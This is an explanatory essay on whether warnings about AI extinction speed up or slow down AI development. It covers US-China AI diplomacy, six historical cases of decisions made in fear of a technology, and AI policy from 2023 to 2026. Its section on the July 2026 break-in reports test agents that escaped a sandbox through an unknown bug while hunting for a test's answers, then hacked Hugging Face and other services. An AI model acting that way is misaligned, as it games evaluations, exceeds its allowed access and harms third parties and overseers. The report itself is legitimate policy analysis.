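Extinction warnings may speed up the AI race by drawing the attention of future competitors, as well as investors, to AI's power. Some listeners may ignore the danger and want the power, while others may accept the danger and decide that someone careful should develop powerful AI first, which is how the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have explained starting their companies.

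In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic people to warn about extinction, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else.

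Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it builds frontier models because some safety research can only be done on them. It also said it held back its first Claude model in 2022 and released it after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This suggests that Anthropic was worried about speeding up the race, at least in its early days.

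Founders have reasons to describe their motives generously, but Altman's email is good evidence because he wasn't writing for the public. Even so, powerful AI might not have come much later without the warnings. Google already owned DeepMind, and the commercial success of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew in far more money and had little to do with fear of extinction. Warnings seem to have added at least one strong competitor to a race that would probably have happened anyway.

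Nick Bostrom made the word "superintelligence" famous as the name of a danger, and the signers of the 2025 statement want to prohibit the technology. But the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and VOA quotes Trump saying that the United States is "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence".

### Reasons to worry about China

The rivalry with China is real. China's State Council aims to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced key parts of a new OpenAI model only two months after its release. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Even oiip's *The Great AI Game*, an Austrian paper subtitled "The Race That Isn't One", describes states and companies using many kinds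 of policies to keep their strategic advantage.

Some of the people who fear AI also fear China. In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes the more immediate argument that America's lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. If AI can find weaknesses in computer systems, whoever has the better model can find and repair them first.

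China's goal in the AI race is less certain. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence. A government can want AI in its factories and army without trying to build a system that outperforms all humans, though it may start trying if it thinks a rival is about to succeed.

Even a serious rivalry doesn't rule out every safety measure. Suppose a law required 30 days of outside testing before each release. If developers kept training their next model in the meantime, each release would come a month late, but the delays would not add up. The law would take at most one month off a lead that Amodei puts at six to twelve months. Fear of China is therefore a weak objection to such a law, though it is a strong one to a long halt by America alone, where displacement is a real possibility.

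A government can also protect its lead by holding its rival back. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. But such restrictions also give China more reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were already ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy while they built up a domestic supply.

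David Sacks has weakened the argument that American AI companies must move fast to beat China, apparently without meaning to. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he told AI companies that he would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. If slower American companies meant a Chinese victory, a voluntary slowdown would be just as dangerous as a compulsory one, so he seems to object more to regulation than to a slower pace.

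### Washington and Beijing

The US and China have begun to discuss AI while they compete over it. When Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, he proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls. China's commerce ministry said that round of trade talks included a first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

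Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. Afterwards both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

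The channel needs much work before it can be useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

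Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would go further than a hotline. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, which the White House put in writing, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

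These agreements show that fear of losing doesn't prevent all cooperation. Neither country wants a runaway agent to shut down a hospital, whichever of them is ahead, so they can warn each other about accidents without much trust. But neither government can use a hotline to check how fast the other is developing AI or to punish it for racing. A hotline would hardly change the amount of trust needed in the two-country example. In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

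The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's udn. Neither government seems to have published any results. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

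## How did decisions made in fear of other technologies turn out?

Both sides of the AI debate appeal to history. The signers of the 2023 pause letter pointed out that society had already paused other technologies, such as human cloning, while James A. Lewis of CSIS lists past panics that came to nothing. Researchers have studied six cases closely enough to compare what people feared, what they decided, what harm or benefit followed, and whether anyone could correct the decision. Critics of alarm can cite three of these cases, defenders can cite two, and both can cite the sixth, the 1974 pause in genetic engineering research.

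### Driving instead of flying

After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Passenger miles were 20 percent lower in October than a year earlier, and 12 percent lower in December. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that 1,595 people died on the roads in the 12 months after the attacks because travellers drove instead of flying. That is about six times his count of 256 passengers killed on the four flights.

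Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for the same month in 1996 to 2000. He added nine to each average because 2001 had been slightly worse than usual even before September. He found 1,505 fatal crashes above this baseline, with an average of 1.06 deaths each. Consistent with his explanation, driving rose most on rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys, and both traffic and deaths returned to normal after a year.

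These are national totals, and Gigerenzer warned that without an experiment he couldn't rule out every other explanation. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of his earlier work, raises the possibility of an ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from group figures. Nobody knows how many of the people who died would otherwise have flown. In a 2009 paper that allowed for weather and road conditions, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon put the toll at 327 deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all. Over three months, their rate is almost three times Gigerenzer's, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both studies found that deaths rose.

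Fear of flying after the September 2001 hijackings became deadly because people drove instead. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles is about as likely to kill someone as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. The drive is about 3,000 miles, so it is about 250 times as dangerous as the flight. Nobody knew at the time whether more hijackings would follow, but they would have had to make flying about 250 times as dangerous before driving across the country became safer.

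Spaniards reacted differently when bombs killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004. They avoided trains for two months, but they also drove less, and road deaths fell. Gigerenzer suggests that this was because Spain has less of a car culture, better public transport and decades of experience with terrorism. He and Wolfgang Gaissmaier later found that people's opportunities to drive, as well as fear, helped explain the American deaths, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Fear and Driving Opportunity Motivated Changes in Driving Behavior After 9/11*.

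The case is good evidence that fear can kill people, but because no government told Americans to drive, it is weak evidence that frightened legislators pass bad laws.

### Nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami caused several reactors to melt down at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson estimated in 2012 that the radiation would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100. Public worry about nuclear safety grew, and by May 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors, which had supplied about 30 percent of its electricity.

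To avoid blackouts, the government set regional targets for saving electricity, which averaged 8.2 percent from 2011 to 2015. It urged households to use fans in summer, or at least to set their air conditioners no lower than 28°C. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) estimates that these campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, based on a comparison of regions with different targets. A region's target depended largely on how much nuclear power it had used before, which has no obvious connection with how well its residents cope with heat. Hot days became deadlier in regions with higher targets, and almost all of the increase was among people over 65.

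That figure is uncertain. For days averaging above 30°C, He and Tanaka's standard error implies that the true effect could be anywhere from about a quarter of their central estimate to one and three-quarter times as large. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, studied only the rise in electricity prices and found extra deaths in very cold weather. Their 2019 working paper estimated at least 1,280 such deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. The same rate nationwide would mean a little over 1,100 deaths a year. The two results are compatible, because He and Tanaka found that higher prices explain only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use. People mostly cut their use in response to public appeals.

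Many of these deaths could have been avoided even with every reactor shut. The government exempted hospitals from many of the power-saving measures, and it could also have told old people to leave their air conditioning on.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors and set dates for closing the rest. Fear after the accident wasn't the only cause, since Germany had had a strong anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s and an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002. *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the closures cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from the greater risk of death from air pollution. The researchers trained a model on hourly power plant data to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running, then compared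 this with what happened. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. An earlier version of the paper estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year within Germany, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with two accidents of the worst grade, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident in about 750 years. If closing them costs €3 billion a year, an accident would have to cost €2.25 trillion for the closures to break even, or €6 trillion if closing them costs €8 billion a year. In 2016 the Japanese government put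 the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, which was less than €200 billion. The calculation leaves out the benefit of having less nuclear waste to store, but even the lower break-even figure is more than ten times the estimated cost of Fukushima.

Even so, 81 percent of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey cited in *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022). Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, whereas nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular coal plant.

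Japan's decision was easier to correct than Germany's. Japan kept most of its reactors and began restarting them in 2015 under stricter safety rules. Germany ran its last three reactors for a few extra months during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, then closed them in April 2023 and began dismantling them.

### Genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops feared that eating them would make people ill and that the new genes would spread to wild plants. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize because some of it was GM. Neighbouring countries such as Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted the maize once it had been milled, so that farmers couldn't plant it.

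The fear that GM crops would harm people's health now looks mistaken. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed some 900 studies and found no good evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It did find that weeds resistant to herbicides had become a serious problem for farmers. Many opponents also disliked the power that the crops gave to seed companies, and that objection doesn't depend on whether the crops are safe to eat.

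Restrictions on GM crops did harm mostly by keeping their benefits from farmers and consumers. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had raised yields by an average of 22 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent, with larger gains in developing countries. Justus Wesseler and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a one-year delay in approving an insect-resistant cowpea would cost Nigeria $33 million to $46 million and lead to 100 to 3,000 deaths. The range for deaths is so wide partly because it is hard to know how many people would die of malnutrition for lack of one crop. Nigeria approved the cowpea for sale in 2019.

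Critics of alarm often cite Golden Rice, a variety developed to prevent blindness and death from vitamin A deficiency. It existed in laboratories by 2000, but no country approved it for farming until the Philippines did in 2021, and a Philippine court revoked the permits in 2024. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that activists were not mainly to blame for the delay, because breeders had struggled to produce a version that yielded as well as ordinary rice. Estimates that attribute the whole delay to activists therefore probably overstate the harm fear caused.

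European countries could have corrected their policy at any time, but nothing required them to review it. They had set no review date and had not said what evidence would satisfy them.

### Thalidomide

The sedative thalidomide is the standard example of a missed warning. The West German company Grünenthal started selling it in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It left more than 10,000 babies around the world with missing or shortened limbs and other injuries, and many of them died in infancy. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961.

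Thalidomide injured few American babies because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it. When the application reached her in September 1960, nobody had publicly linked the drug to birth defects. She objected that the company's evidence of safety was poor, and later that some patients had reported nerve damage. Her power to refuse came from a law that Congress passed in 1938, in alarm after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people. Her own decision came from careful review rather than fear.

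Her refusal probably prevented thousands of injuries. Around 5,000 of the affected babies were West German, and about four times as many babies were born in the United States as in West Germany. If American women had taken the drug as widely and for as long, about 20,000 of their babies might have been injured. The number would have been lower, though, because the American company planned to start selling the drug in early 1961, less than a year before the withdrawal in Germany.

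Public alarm came afterwards, in July 1962, when The Washington Post told Kelsey's story. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, but his bill had stalled. Congress passed a version of it that October without a dissenting vote. The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since it worked well as a sedative. Legislators had used the alarm to pass a measure that dealt mainly with another problem, though one they had studied for more than two years.

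The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law did more harm than good. The number of new drugs fell by more than half, and he likened the net loss to patients to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas later found that the productivity of drug research had also fallen in Britain, though by less, so the law probably caused only part of the decline. But the FDA also reviewed about 3,400 older products and judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. The law's requirement for proper trials gave doctors much better evidence about the drugs they prescribed, a benefit that Peltzman's method valued little. In 1992, after years of pressure from people with AIDS, the FDA corrected part of the problem by creating a faster route to approval for drugs against serious diseases.

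### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. By the end of that year, ten states had held votes on a freeze, and voters in nine of them had backed it. The House of Representatives passed a resolution for a freeze in 1983, but the Senate rejected it, and President Reagan opposed it throughout.

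Nobody carried out the nuclear freeze, so historians argue about the indirect effects of the campaign for it. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives protesters in America and Europe much of the credit for making Reagan negotiate. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, credited the American military build-up instead. The treaty went further than the protesters had asked, because a freeze in 1982 would have left Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe in place. NATO's deployment of new missiles in 1983, despite huge protests, gave the United States something to trade away.

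Both accounts may be partly right. In 1981 Reagan offered to give up the new missiles if the Soviets gave up theirs, partly to calm European opinion. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, which had little to do with American ballots, mattered more than either account suggests. Nobody can say how many lives the movement saved, because there is no reliable figure for the chance of nuclear war. Its supporters can fairly say that frightened citizens demanded something specific that both sides could inspect, and that the demand did no obvious harm.

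### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment and to think hard before starting a third. Researchers appear to have complied.

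The pause ended in February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger. The riskiest permitted experiments needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into formal rules for the research it funded.

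In 1979 researchers tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were much less able to cause infection than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules that year and exempted most experiments over the next few years. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by altered bacteria, eight years after the pause began.

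Critics of alarm can point out that the danger never appeared. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that the precautions were unnecessary. Defenders can reply that nobody knew this in 1974, and that finding out required pausing a few kinds of research for seven months and taking extra precautions for several years. The alarm was false, but the pause was still a sound decision given what was known at the time.

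Public fear did not lead to a ban either. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by plans for a laboratory at Harvard, imposed its own moratorium and appointed a panel of residents with no expertise in the field. The panel questioned scientists on both sides for months and recommended letting the work go ahead with slightly stricter precautions than the national ones.

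Several things made this pause easier than a pause in AI would be. The people who asked for it were pausing their own work, whereas most signers of the 2023 letter did not run AI laboratories. The institutes also funded much of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists in the 1970s worked in public institutions, and that commercial interests would make Asilomar harder to repeat. The conference also left out biological weapons, which probably made agreement easier.

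### The disaster that did not happen

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved memory by storing years as two digits, so computers might have read 2000 as 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending to fix the Y2K bug range from $300 billion to $600 billion. Only minor failures followed when 2000 began. Many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax, while many programmers believed they had averted a disaster.

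Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a danger is real, and that precautions would prevent 90 percent of the disasters a real danger would cause. With precautions in place, nothing would ever happen if the danger was imaginary, and nothing would happen 90 percent of the time if it was real. So when nothing happens, the chance that the danger was real falls only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. A quiet new year is therefore weak evidence of whether the precautions worked or the alarm was false.

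The best way to judge whether the Y2K precautions were needed is to look at countries that took fewer of them. Countries such as Italy and South Korea spent far less than the United States, and they also had few serious problems. The comparison is imperfect, because these countries relied less on old computers and benefited from corrections that American software companies had already made. It still suggests that the bug was real but that much of the money was wasted. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that organisations should have waited for less important systems to fail and repaired them then.

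No such comparison would be possible for human extinction. If a pause worked, there would be no second planet that went ahead without one.

### Covid

The writer Michael Lind compared the AI warnings with the response to the pandemic in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (September 2026), under the line "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". He thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI's dangers, because AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. He also cites Lina Khan's point that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products.

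"Panic" is a poor description of the response to Covid as a whole, because the danger was real. World Health Organization researchers estimated 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 (range 13.2 to 16.6 million). Several governments did too little in early 2020. The emergency effort that followed included vaccines, which Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated prevented about 14.4 million Covid deaths in their first year (range 13.7 to 15.9 million).

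Lind's comparison is stronger for particular measures. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies in 2023 and found that pupils had lost about 35 percent of a school year's learning and still hadn't made it up more than two years later. Denmark reopened its primary schools in April 2020, while some American cities kept theirs closed for more than a year. Officials in those cities knew how schools elsewhere had fared, so they had less excuse for closures in early 2021 than in the first frightened weeks of the pandemic. Estimates for lockdowns in general vary more. Seth Flaxman and colleagues calculated in 2020 that restrictions had saved 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries, but their model attributed nearly all of the fall in infections to government measures, including any that came from people choosing to stay home.

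Officials could count Covid cases and deaths every day and change course if a measure failed, although many did so too slowly. They would have no such counts for judging a rule meant to prevent extinction by AI, because that disaster hasn't happened.

Thalidomide is also a problem for Lind's reliance on existing law. Kelsey could stop the drug without a new law because the existing one let her act before anyone sold it. West Germany had no such law, so its courts could deal with Grünenthal only after babies had been born with defects. The law Khan cites also punishes companies after they have released a dangerous product. This works for most harms, but it can't work for extinction, which would leave no one to enforce the law.

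### What separates the cases

| Case | What people feared | What they decided | Estimated effect | Could they correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving after September 2001 | More hijackings | To drive instead of flying | 1,600 to 2,300 extra road deaths | Yes, within a year |
| Fukushima: Japan | Another meltdown | To shut all reactors and save electricity | About 7,700 deaths a year from the saving campaigns, or about 1,100 from higher prices alone | Yes, but slowly |
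| Fukushima: Germany | Another meltdown | To close all reactors for good | A cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year | Hardly |
| GM crops | Illness and the spread of new genes | To delay or refuse approval | 100 to 3,000 deaths from a one-year delay to one crop in Nigeria | Yes, but nothing prompted a review |
| Thalidomide | Dangerous drugs | To require proof that drugs work | More than 1,000 ineffective products identified, but less than half as many new drugs | Partly, after 30 years |
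| Nuclear freeze | Nuclear war | To negotiate, though not to freeze | Unknown | Yes, either side could leave the treaty |
| Recombinant DNA | Escaped bacteria | To pause, then permit the work with precautions | No known harm, and a short delay | Yes, from 1979 |

In each decision that went badly, people compared the feared option with safety instead of with whatever would replace it. American travellers didn't weigh the danger of driving. Japanese officials worried about blackouts and gave too little thought to the danger of heat for pensioners. In Germany, coal replaced nuclear power. With AI, a model from a careless company might replace one from a more careful company.

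Defining the hazard also helps. Berg's letter named particular experiments, so researchers knew what to stop and could later test whether those experiments were dangerous. Opponents of GM crops often objected to the whole technology, and no single test could have reassured them. As a target, "superintelligence" is closer to GM crops, although a specific ability, such as breaking into other companies' computers, would be closer to Berg's experiments.

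The scientists who paused in 1974 also planned from the start to meet and reconsider. Germany began similarly, shutting down its oldest reactors for three months while a commission studied the question, but it then wrote closing dates into law. With a review date, someone has to defend the rule again after the fear has faded, though the review may still be a poor one.

These features may get too much credit. Asilomar went well partly because the bacteria turned out to be harmless. If they had been dangerous, a seven-month pause and a conference might not have been enough, and people would now cite the meeting as an example of scientists regulating themselves too lightly.

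### How much six cases can prove

These cases, like the German bomb and the missile gap, are too famous to show how often fear leads to bad decisions. On a generous count, three of the six went badly (counting the Fukushima shutdowns as one). Even if they were a random sample of all decisions ever made in fear of a technology, three out of six would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 12 to 88 percent.

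In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner looked beyond the famous examples and examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms about health or the environment. They judged only four to be clearly false. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or governments had never regulated it. All three researchers were sympathetic to precaution, and others might classify the cases differently. Still, their result is a reason to check whether an alleged false alarm was false before using it as an argument.

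Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that using history to dismiss the dangers of AI is risky, because AI progresses exponentially and unpredictably. If so, history can't show that the dangers are real either. They also discuss the objection that nobody wrote rules for aircraft before working out how to fly, and reply that AI is already in use.

The record also has a survivorship bias that a larger sample would not remove. People can only look back on technologies that did not kill everyone, so the absence of past extinctions is weak evidence that warnings of extinction are false. The record is more useful for designing precautions, because a precaution can do harm whether or not the fear behind it was justified. If closing a nuclear reactor leaves old people without air conditioning, some will die of heat even if the reactor would never have melted down.

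## What did governments and developers decide after the alarms of 2023 and 2026?

No company stopped training and no government imposed a moratorium after the pause letter of March 2023. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter, not agreeing to a pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI in July.

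Governments responded more to the extinction statement, and the link is clearest in Britain. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech that October he quoted the statement, then said people didn't need to be "losing sleep over" the danger and that Britain would not rush to regulate. He also announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration doesn't mention extinction or commit anyone to a particular rule.

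The link is weaker for President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. Its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security, but not extinction. The order did require companies to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a level no known model had reached, and to share their safety test results. It also included the ability to evade human control among the dangers that justified monitoring a model. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found plenty more to worry about. By Reed's account Biden was already worried, so the film probably had little influence on the order.

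The timing of these decisions doesn't show that the warnings caused them, because ChatGPT had made AI famous a few months earlier and governments would have paid attention anyway. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before either text existed.

Some of what governments did in 2023 was easy to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the United States renamed the one it had set up in 2023 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes kept testing models. Setting them up was among the sounder decisions of the period by the process test, since they cost little and produce evidence governments can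 use whether the danger is large or small.

### California's two bills

California came closest to a strict law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and one of its official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had released the extinction statement. The bill covered disasters smaller than extinction, such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors every year.

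Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on evidence. He then asked a group of academics to study the question. A year later, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It has no audit or shutdown requirement.

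Newsom followed a reasonable process, whether or not he was right to veto SB 1047. He gave his reasons, sought advice and signed a different bill, SB 53. But companies had lobbied hard against SB 1047, and SB 53 lets each developer decide how much safety is enough. Anyone who expects developers in a hurry to decide badly can argue that, after a year of study, California left the solution out of the law.

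Congress passed no general AI safety law in these years. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes websites remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. Victims had told Congress what happened to them, and members could vote without agreeing on a forecast about AI. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal to bar states from regulating AI.

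### The break-in and the letter

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its agents used a previously unknown bug to escape the test environment while looking for the test's answers, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

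On 28 July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". By one count, 1,171 people signed, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

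The letter's signers want the means to slow down later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thinks so many people could sign because this did not require them to agree that the time had come, or on how bad things might get. OpenAI replied just as carefully that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

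The agents' attacks probably didn't prompt the letter, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* says they did. The letter's argument is a prediction about automated research, and it doesn't mention a break-in. Employees were passing the letter around before it came out, according to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Anthropic didn't disclose until 30 July, two days after the letter appeared, that its own models had got into three organisations' systems. The Hugging Face attack may still have brought in more signatures, and probably did.

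### The first pause

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical. Astra had no part in the attack, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

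OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and continued with smaller ones. It also moved risky work into more isolated systems and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Automated monitors had to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

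Altman presented the pause as keeping a promise, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). The article also mentions a Financial Times report, which OpenAI denied, that the company had dissolved its central team for assessing catastrophic risks.

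The largest run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release it with stronger safeguards.

### A resignation and a scramble

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months there. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he also suggested stopping a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

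The resignation drew more attention when his colleagues at Anthropic gave their own warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlighted this admission along with the resignation. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could come "in the next few years" and that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. In the same article, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said she was shocked, but that some of the messaging could be marketing before the companies sold shares.

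The warnings were narrower than most of the headlines. Hubinger said the risk from present models was low. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Both men worried about future systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Their posts are good evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe, but contain no new test result that an outsider could check.

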